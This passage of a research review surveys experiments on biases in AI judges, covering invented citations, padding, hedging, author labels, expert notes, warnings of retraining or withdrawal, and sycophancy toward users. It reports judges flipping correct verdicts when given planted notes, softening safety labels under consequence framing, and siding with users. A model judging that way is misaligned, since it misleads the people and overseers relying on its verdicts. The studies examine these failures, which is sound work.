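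In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues used the same three kinds of alteration to compare two judges from 2024 with five from 2026. Each judge chose between a better and a worse answer to the same question. GPT-4-Turbo invented references, which the experimenters attached to the worse answer in some prompts and to the better one in others. They also tested answers that GPT-4-Turbo had padded with redundant sentences or rewritten in an emotional tone. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each judge chose the altered answer.

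| Judge | Reference on worse answer | Reference on better answer | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer | Emotional tone on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 | +13 | +9 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 | +2 | −4 | −61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 | −4 | −19 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 | −1 | −12 | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 | −2 | −11 | −60 |
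| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 | −1 | −10 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 | −1 | −18 | −68 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it came with an invented reference, and every other judge chose it less often. For the 2026 judges, adding a reference to the better answer changed 26 to 35 more verdicts per 100 than rerunning the same comparison did, so randomness does not explain the effect.

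The newer judges may have had good reason to react this way. Some of the references were absurd, such as a 1994 interview in which Nelson Mandela supposedly explains that a young bird's last step is to leave the nest. A made-up source is a reason to distrust whoever wrote the answer, at least where the judge can't check the answer itself. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real references could show whether the judges were wrong to react as they did. In the meantime, a good answer risks a much worse verdict if it cites a source that looks invented.

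Invented references did mislead other 2026 judges. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods. In each pair, a model had added fabricated citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B only 51.0%.

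Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did without the citations, so hard questions could account for some of the mistakes. But they also tested 500 pairs from the same source in which the wrong answer was assertive and the right one hesitant, and the three judges picked the right answer 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time. The citations therefore probably caused most of the mistakes. These citations were also part of the answer's prose, while Lukassen and colleagues added theirs in brackets to a finished answer, where an odd one is easier to spot. A judge that discounts clumsily added citations may therefore still trust ones that fit the text.

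*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on about 220,000 prompts that paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Both kinds of citation raised the models' hallucination rates, and the increase was largest when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Legal claims were less affected than other claims, and the prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference.

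### Length, tone and polish

Padding an answer helped it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the 2026 judges chose the better answer 10 to 19 points less often when it was padded, even though they were instructed to ignore length. Padding the worse answer made little difference because they already rejected it more than 90% of the time, which left little room for the rate to rise. A test that pads only the worse answer will therefore make a judge that penalizes padding look neutral.

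Other results on length depend on the judge and the measure. *Reliability without Validity* reports almost no length bias in any of its 21 judges on one benchmark, though it warns against assuming the same of other tasks. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two other models favoured answers padded with filler, Claude slightly favoured the shorter version, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. All five usually, and rightly, chose a complete answer over one that had been cut short.

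*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that meaningless extra text also had little effect on the scores a system gave to written responses to scenarios, and that repeating text generally lowered them. Older scoring systems that did not use language models had given higher marks for repeated text. Spelling errors made a noticeable difference in the newer system only when they affected more than 30% of the characters.

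Emotional tone had the largest effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 points less often. This is hard to call an error, because both answers were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which a rewrite can easily spoil. In one angry solution to a simple sum, the writer begins by asking whether they really have to spell it out, and a person who wanted help might well prefer the other answer.

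Polished formatting rarely misled the judges that Yin and colleagues tested. The judges picked the right answer 91% to 98% of the time, even though it was in plain text and the wrong one had typeset equations and step headings. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases, including length, authority and assertiveness, and describes an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as highly susceptible to several of them.

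### Code that does the same thing

Program code allows a cleaner test, since comments and variable names have no effect on what a program computes. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 problems in each of five programming languages, with one right and one wrong solution to each. They had models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B judge whether each program did its task. They then made six superficial changes to the programs. Four added a comment that an expert wrote the code, that a beginner wrote it, that it was correct, or that it did some other task. The other two gave variables random names and inserted functions that the program never used.

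A comment declaring the code correct gave the strongest boost. It raised the share of all Python programs that GPT-4o accepted from 61% to 71%, and the share that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 33% to 63%. Llama's accuracy also rose, from 66% to 71%, because it had been rejecting too many correct programs. This improvement was accidental, since the comment appeared on correct and incorrect programs alike and carried no information. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this bias.

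Comments that misdescribed the task lowered acceptance the most. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of correct Java programs without these comments and 59.8% with them. Claiming that an expert wrote the code had a much smaller effect, changing accuracy by less than five percentage points for these four judges in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript.

Adding eight unused functions, which made the programs more than five times as long, raised the share of Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 58% to 71%. Adding only one had no consistent effect. Random variable names of two or more letters also raised acceptance, and longer names raised it further, though people would probably find such code harder to read. These judges all date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may react differently, as they do to padding in prose.

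### Confidence and doubt

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added phrases expressing confidence or doubt to 2,000 answers to factual questions. Five LLM judges then classified each answer as correct or incorrect. The judges also received the reference answer, so the added phrases should not have affected their verdicts.

Models often accepted far fewer correct answers when the wording expressed doubt. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded plainly, but only 73.7% when they expressed doubt. For Llama 3 8B, acceptance fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo, however, accepted slightly more answers when they expressed doubt. Confident wording didn't help, and GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of the answers written that way. Human annotators were almost equally accurate with all three wordings.

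The penalty for expressing doubt was large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. After Lee and colleagues added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's answers, it won only 22.8%. Using this judge to train a model would teach that model to hide its uncertainty.

On factual questions, persuasive language seems to sway model judges less than it used to. The judges that Yin and colleagues tested in 2026 almost always chose a hesitant right answer over an assertive wrong one. Research papers are harder to judge because there is no answer key and a reviewer can't rerun the experiments. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote 60 papers, and the scores from three model reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. But some of the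 rewrites changed the substance, and one of the four prompts told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer, so this figure does not measure the effect of style alone.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of confident wording more carefully. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, and told it to keep the content the same. Six language models, acting as reviewers, scored every version from 1 to 10. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one. The ratio ranged from 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

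With a pass mark of 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged version for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%, giving a flip rate of 23.8% and a net shift of 18.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a similar flip rate, 25.2%, but a net shift of only 5.0%. Much of its flipping was probably noise, since its scores for the same unchanged paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with 0.49 for Sonnet. Rewrites that imitated native and non-native English flipped 16.0% of Sonnet's decisions, but about equally in both directions.

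Most of the difference came from a penalty for hedging. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, while the originals had 1.5 and the confident versions 0.8. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them.

Part of this penalty may be fair. In one sample rewrite, a method preserves a paper's content in the confident version but is only "seeking to preserve" it in the hedged version, which is a weaker claim. But both versions describe the same experiments, which a reviewer can assess directly.

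*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment in which assertive claims of novelty generally raised the scores from five language models acting as reviewers, and cautious claims generally lowered them. A model that reads only the abstract cannot verify such claims, so an author who exaggerates may outscore one who describes the same work honestly.

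## Does it matter what the judge is told about the text?

People who give a judge a text often also tell it something about the text, sometimes without meaning to. A filename may contain the author's name, or a colleague may have left a note that the work looks incomplete. To test how this affects verdicts, experimenters change only the statement about the text and keep the text and the question fixed. The statement comes from whoever runs the judge, unlike the appeals to authority that a writer puts inside an essay. As with hedges, whether it should affect the verdict depends on the question and on what the judge can check.

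### The author's nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models each write 50 short statements of opinion on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. The models were o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large, all released between November 2024 and January 2025. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements on a scale from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source, and the other nine attributed the statement to an unspecified language model, to one of the four models by name, to "a person", or to a person from France, China or the US.

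With no source named, average agreement was above 90%, which is unsurprising because the models were rating opinions that they and similar models had written. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6.2 percentage points. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

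Some individual ratings fell to 0 when the author's nationality was given. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should accept the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal healthcare 0.95 from "a person" and 0 from an American, because it did not fit the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judge a statement by what its author would be expected to believe, and are not hostile to Chinese people as such.

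An author's nationality is poor evidence about whether Taiwan should be independent. If anything, an author who disagrees with their own government is less likely to be repeating propaganda, so the label should have raised agreement with the statement. However, the prompt asked only for "your agreement", and a model might have taken this as a question about whether the statement suited its author.

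Statements defending Beijing's position would help to test this explanation. The Chinese label should raise agreement with them if the models judge by the view they expect the author to hold, but lower it if the models distrust Chinese authors. The experiment had few such statements because each model wrote the position it thought was right. On Gaza, the Chinese label raised DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 1.2 points, which general distrust would not explain.

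In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) looked for a similar penalty in the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. He asked them to score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10, and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey.md" to "Document_from_Chen.md". Each model scored each version 152 times. On average, the name Chen lowered Claude's and Gemini's scores by 0.05 points and did not change GPT's.

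Some effects on single documents were larger than these averages. Gemini scored a sample exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen's name than under Sergey's, and a book extract 0.35 points lower. With so many repeats, noise can't explain either difference. A name is not evidence about the quality of prose the judge can read, so both shifts are errors, and either could change the result for a text near a pass mark. These results don't show that newer models have lost the bias that Germani and Spitale found, because a question about writing quality is unlikely to bring in an author's politics.

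### Human authors, machine authors and the judge itself

Telling the judge whether a person or a machine wrote a statement had little effect on agreement in the 2025 experiment. Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model changed average ratings by less than one point. Popov had models write 90 further texts, and all three judges scored them slightly lower, by 0.11 to 0.13 points, when the filename named a language model than when it named a person.

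The effect can be far larger when the judge has to choose between passages. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI judges chose between passages by how well they matched a literary style. Swapping the "human" and "AI" labels shifted their choices by 34.3 percentage points in favour of the passage labelled human. Describing the machine author as "an award-winning AI" did not remove the preference. Because these judges had to choose, the gap between this figure and the tenth of a point in Popov's test may be smaller than it looks.

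A judge may also be told that a text is its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences, so that its writing style would not identify it. The judges first rated these selections from 1 to 7 without labels. Chae and colleagues then paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had rated similarly, and showed the judge each selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model".

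The "your own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points on average, and all ten judges rated selections higher under it. Whether the label was true made almost no difference. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. Compared with ratings of unlabelled selections, Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its ratings under the "your own" label, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its ratings under the "another language model" label.

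The label gave the judge almost no information about quality, because the unlabelled test did not show that a model's own work was usually better by its own standards. Eight of the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections once the analysis allowed for quality and for how strict each judge was, and the other two gave nearly everything similar ratings. In a second test, on research proposals, the "your own" label produced a smaller rise of 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, but it lowered ratings for feasibility.

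A filename containing the judge's own brand has a less consistent effect. Compared with rival brands' names, Claude's name lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for Popov's book extract by 0.56 points and raised its score for the exam answer by 0.75. The effect also depends on how the judge receives the label. In a further test on the exam answer, Claude's name raised the score by 0.69 points compared with a neutral filename when Popov sent the text through one service. It added nothing in a different set-up, and it lowered the score by 0.28 points when Claude opened the document as an uploaded file.

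### A note from someone who has already checked

An expert's opinion of a text is better evidence than its author's name. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested how a note giving such an opinion affects a judge that can also check the work for itself. The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They assessed about 980 tasks that AI agents had attempted, such as fixing software, reorganizing files and answering questions from the web. The judges could read the record of the agent's work and use tools to inspect the results, for example by querying a database.

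Each judge first decided three times whether the agent had succeeded, without a note, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. It then decided three more times with a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. Automatic checks supplied the correct answer for each task. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Correct verdicts that changed with the note | Wrong verdicts that changed with the note |
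|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% |

Ignoring the expert would not have been rational either. Suppose a judge is right 76% of the time, as Opus was without a note, and an expert is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the probability that the expert is right is

(0.90 × 0.24) / (0.90 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.76) ≈ 0.74.

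A judge should accept the expert's verdict if it knows only these averages, but not if its own check has settled the question. In one task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it made the same checks but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the work.

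When a verdict changed from right to wrong, the judge had often reached the correct conclusion before reversing it. A panel of three models that compared the runs found this pattern in 67% of such changes for Sonnet and 75% for Opus. Human annotators classified 97 such changes from all four judges and found it in 73%. In the other cases, the judge invented a reason to agree with the note or stopped checking too soon.

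All four judges changed their verdict more often when the note was right, so they probably gave some weight to their own evidence, though their wrong verdicts may also have been less firm. A better test of rationality would vary the reviewer's accuracy and tell the judge what it is. For example, some notes could come from a reviewer who is right nine times in ten and others from one who is right half the time. A rational judge would give the first reviewer more weight, but would not follow either reviewer against a decisive check. In this experiment, the notes always opposed the judge's usual verdict, so they were wrong about three-quarters of the time, and the judge had no way to infer that.

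On four of the five sets of tasks, claims of failure in the notes overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success did. On the database tasks, for instance, the rates were 61% for claims of failure and 34% for claims of success. The exception was a set of software repairs, where agents had often left passing tests behind.

To find out which parts of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts and a list of seven or nine kinds of fault, and asked which faults were present. The notes mentioned every fault on the list. They counted the faults Sonnet left unmarked without a note, then measured what share of those it marked with one. If Sonnet marks two of seven faults without the note and three of the other five with it, the effect is 3/5, or 60%.

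| What varied | Wording of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion or check | An expert found that the work has these faults | 65.2% |
| | An expert flagged these faults, which the judge should verify | 21.6% |
| Source of an assertion | Domain expert | 79.8% |
| | Reviewer | 68.5% |
| | No source beyond "Note" | 61.9% |
| | Automated checker | 53.5% |
| | Earlier LLM judge | 38.1% |
| Confidence of an automated checker | "Definitely" | 62.4% |
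| | "Likely" | 40.9% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35.3% |
| | "Possibly" | 21.9% |

A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a placebo note of equal length, though the paper gives no figure for either. So the judge was responding to the claim, not just to the mention of an expert. Small differences in the table may not be meaningful, because two differently worded assertions from a domain expert had effects of 65.2% and 79.8%.

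A rational judge would also give more weight to experts than to automated checkers, and to "definitely" than to "possibly". The size of the effect is harder to defend, since the judge could look for each fault itself. Telling the judge that an expert had flagged the faults, but asking it to verify them, had only a third of the effect of a flat assertion. Someone who wants to pass on a colleague's suspicion would therefore do better to ask the judge to check it. The fault lists had no answer key, so this test can't show how many of the extra faults were real.

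An average of 11% of correct verdicts changed when the note was from a reviewer who admitted to having only skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete, compared with 31% for the confident expert. Some of the 11% may be noise, because the paper does not report how often verdicts would differ between two sets of three runs without a note.

### What happens after the verdict

A statement about the consequences of a verdict is not evidence about the text. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, April 2026) tested such statements on three judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The judges labelled 1,520 chatbot responses safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a planned total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The other three each gave one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring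 models would be permanently withdrawn, or high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlight was towards leniency, and it came with the promise of deployment. On 150 borderline responses from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, the share that DeepSeek-R1 labelled unsafe fell by 9.8 percentage points, from 33.1% to 23.3%. The warning about retraining lowered that share by 7.1 points, and the warning about withdrawal lowered it by 2.3.

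Some leniency could be reasonable, because the line between safe and unsafe is vague and a judge might want stronger evidence before giving a verdict that could get a model withdrawn. By the same reasoning, the judge should be stricter when a wrong "safe" verdict could expose millions of people to harmful answers. Comparing messages with opposite stakes is therefore a good test, and DeepSeek-R1 failed it on HarmBench. But on WildGuard, a second safety benchmark, the promise of deployment made the same judge slightly stricter on all four types of response.

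Averaged over the two benchmarks, the detailed results show shifts towards leniency of 0.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the judge and the message, whereas the paper's summary gives 2.2 to 3.5. Of the 72 combinations of judge, message, benchmark and response type, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 not at all. The three messages share one baseline run, though, so if that run happened to be strict, all three would appear to cause leniency. Gupta and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they have no repeat baseline to rule this out.

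They also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that people can't detect the influence by reading the reasoning. However, the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which should appear at least occasionally in reasoning about harmful content, so a count of zero suggests that the search may not have worked.

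The experiment also lacks a placebo like the one Brown and colleagues used. All three messages began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described an official evaluation, while the baseline prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant. An equally official-looking message that mentioned no consequences would show whether the judges responded to the stakes or only to the extra text.

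## Does the judge side with the user?

People who use a language model as a judge often reveal which verdict they want. Before the judge marks an essay, a student may mention having written it, which suggests they hope for a good mark. A lawyer who dislikes a verdict may object and ask again, which is called pushback. These situations need separate tests because an objection may contain a good argument, which can justify changing the verdict. A preference stated beforehand rarely contains an argument, so it should seldom change the verdict.

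### Feedback on a text the user likes

An early test comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had five assistants of the time (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B) comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. Each assistant commented on a text once without any remark from the user. It then commented again after the user had said that they really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 decided whether each new comment was more positive than the original one. For a remark r,

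positivity(r) = (texts with a more positive comment after r) / (all texts).

Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy as how much more positive an assistant's feedback on a text was when the user's remarks suggested they favoured it than when the remarks suggested the opposite. A judge that ignores such remarks scores zero. The assistants were more positive about texts the user liked or had written, and more negative about texts the user disliked.

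This measure counts how often the comments became warmer but not by how much, and a comment can become warmer while listing the same faults. A teacher might reasonably soften the tone for a student who wrote the essay. A change is harder to excuse when the user only likes or dislikes somebody else's argument.

Siding with the user is harder to justify when a question has a known answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest fall for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4. Such a tentative opinion is weak evidence at best. Sharma and colleagues attribute this tendency to agree with users partly to training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer answers that match their views.

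### How firmly the user states an opinion

Later experiments vary how the user expresses the opinion. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, started with 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model turned each question into ten statements. Two were plain claims, one affirmative and one negative. The other eight added "I believe", "I am convinced", "the user believes" or "the user is convinced" to the start of each claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times each. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers from 0 to 3 on each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a maximum of 15.

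Answers to questions scored close to zero, and answers to statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale. Part of this gap is built into the grading, because the model can hardly show excessive agreement when a neutral question gives it no opinion to agree with.

The differences among the statements are better evidence. Dubois and colleagues modeled the odds that an answer gets a higher sycophancy score, and their estimates were −0.14 for plain claims, 0.72 for beliefs and 0.82 for convictions. Going from a plain claim to a belief multiplies the odds by about 2.4 (e^0.86), while going from a belief to a conviction multiplies them by only 1.1. Saying that somebody holds the view mattered much more than saying how firmly they hold it. "I" had a somewhat larger effect than "the user", with estimates of 0.88 and 0.66.

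These grades describe how agreeable an answer is, and a model can be agreeable without changing its verdict. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured verdicts directly. They added a short hint to each prompt, such as "I think maybe it's A" or "I think it's not A", and made the models answer with a single word. Their score compares how often a model gives an answer when the user hints at it with how often it gives the same answer when the user hints against it:

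S = log₁₀ [ (P(A | hint for A) + τ) / (P(A | hint against A) + τ) ].

The constant τ, set to 0.000001, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model was ten times as likely to choose A when the user favoured it.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 4B on 500 prompts from each of three sets. In one set, the models judged whether a person who described a social conflict was in the wrong. In another, they chose the better of two answers to a question (pairwise judging), and in the third they answered contested yes/no questions. The models were most easily swayed in pairwise judging. Even Opus 4.6, the steadiest model on this task, averaged 0.25, which corresponds to choosing A 1.8 times as often when the user favoured it. Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35, compared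 with 0.52 on the social conflicts.

The highest scores exaggerate the differences between models because they depend on τ. Mistral's top score was 5.97, out of a maximum of about 6. By the formula, that score means Mistral chose A about 93% of the time when the user pushed for it and never when the user pushed against it. If it had chosen A just once in 500 prompts when the user pushed against it, the score would have dropped to 2.7, though its behaviour would have been practically the same.

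Confident wording generally raised the scores, especially when the hint was an imperative. On pairwise judging, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.28 with a tentative imperative to 1.83 with a confident one, but stayed near zero when the hint was a question. A model that obeys an imperative may be treating it as an instruction, which is a different fault from flattery. On the contested questions, Haiku 4.5 instead tended to side against confident users, with a score of −0.35.

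Much newer models also resist some confident users. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* tested 106 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on yes/no questions about personal decisions such as what to name a cat. The models resisted "right?", and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement on average than the same sentence with "right?". If certainty always increased agreement, the "right?" version would have drawn more. Part of the gap may arise because the tentative version can be read as asking only whether Luna might be better.

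But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by an average of 24 points compared with the plain question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on Luna". Both wordings reveal the same preference, so the lower agreement after "right?" seems to come from the form of the question and not from the user's opinion. The preference is also a fair reason to agree about a cat's name, since the better name is largely the one its owner prefers, but it has no bearing on whether an argument is valid.

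### When the user is one of the parties

A user can have a stake in the verdict without stating an opinion. Someone who reports a quarrel to a moderator, for example, is usually one of the people in it. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation* (2026), Farzi, Dietz and Carton took Wikipedia discussions that ended in a personal attack and replaced one speaker's username with "Me", leaving everything else unchanged. They asked four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4.1 mini) whether the conversation ended in an attack, who made the attack, and whose behaviour was more problematic. Some prompts included the attacking message and others left it out. The table shows how often the models answered yes or named the attacker.

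| Question | Attack shown | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | Yes | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| | No | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |
| Who made a personal attack? | Yes | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| | No | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Did it end in a personal attack? | Yes | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| | No | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |

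The word "Me" had almost no effect on whether the models identified an attack, but it made them less likely to blame the attacker. Most of this drop in blame came from two small models. When the attack was shown, blame fell by 19.6 points for Llama and 18.2 for Qwen, but by only 3.1 for Mistral and 2.1 for GPT-4.1 mini. The averages therefore probably overstate the effect for a commercial judge.

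The models seemed to blame the right person more often when "Me" was someone other than the attacker. Farzi and colleagues found that this gain came mostly from conversations with few people. In a two-person conversation, a model that avoids blaming "Me" can only choose the attacker. When naming who made a visible attack, the models gained 13.1 points in two-person conversations and lost 0.7 in six-person ones.

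In the paper, up to 40.6% of initially correct verdicts became wrong when the attacker was "Me". The highest rate was for verdicts on blame with the attack hidden, where the net fall in correct verdicts was 9.9 points. Some of these changes must be noise, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. On the yes/no question with the attack hidden, 17.1% of initially correct answers became wrong, even though the overall rate of correct answers did not fall.

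The answer option "Me" may also affect the verdict, because a model that answers "Me" could seem to be accusing itself. Reluctance to give that answer would look the same as siding with the user. Calling the speaker "the user" instead would help to separate these explanations. In a real complaint, someone's decision to report the quarrel might be weak evidence that they were wronged, but it should count for little once the judge can read the conversation.

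### Politically loaded terms

Vocabulary can reveal a user's side too. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of policy questions that differed only in terms associated with opposing political camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten topics in the US, the UK and Australia. Ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered each version five times, both on a five-point scale and in free text that other models scored.

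All ten models shifted towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, by 0.74 points on average. Changing the vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. Reversals were more common on the five-point scale than in free text. The closed models differed widely on that scale, with GPT-6 Luna reversing in 20.9% of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversing in at most 0.9%.

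Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms are not strict synonyms. An asylum seeker might well admit to being undocumented but deny being illegal, so the two terms differ in meaning as well as tone. The models may be responding to what the terms imply about migrants, what they reveal about the user, or both.

In a further experiment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues separated the effect of the user from that of the wording by keeping the questions neutral and putting a short biography of the user before them. When the biography called the user liberal or conservative, every model analysed moved towards the user's side. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

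So Haiku 5.5 almost never changed sides because of the terms, but it did adjust its answers to a user who stated their politics. That is sycophancy, because the user's ideology is not evidence about which policy is better. But the models were giving opinions on questions with no answer key. A judge deciding whether an argument about asylum is valid has more to base its answer on.

### The same counterargument in two settings

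Pushback is harder to interpret than an opinion stated beforehand, because a judge that changes its verdict after a user's rebuttal may have either deferred to the user or been persuaded by the rebuttal. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated these possibilities by giving models the same counterargument in two settings.

Kim and Khashabi took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests, covering common sense, logic, medicine and general academic knowledge. Eight models answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. For each model, the researchers then picked questions on which another model had reached a different answer. They aimed for a sample in which the model's own answer was right about half the time. Whenever it was wrong, the other model's answer was right.

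In the rebuttal setting, the user replied to the model's answer with the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final choice. The message was formal and contained no phrases such as "I think". In the side-by-side setting, the model received the question, its original answer and the competing answer in a single prompt, and had to select the more accurate answer.

The question, the two pieces of reasoning and the model that judges them are the same in both settings, so a counterargument should do about equally well in each. The side-by-side rate shows how convincing the model finds the counterargument when nobody is objecting. If the model accepts the same counterargument more often as a rebuttal, the increase comes from the setting, not the quality of the reasoning.

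| Model | Accepted as a rebuttal | Accepted side by side | Right answer abandoned after a rebuttal | Right answer abandoned side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
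| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 31.1% |

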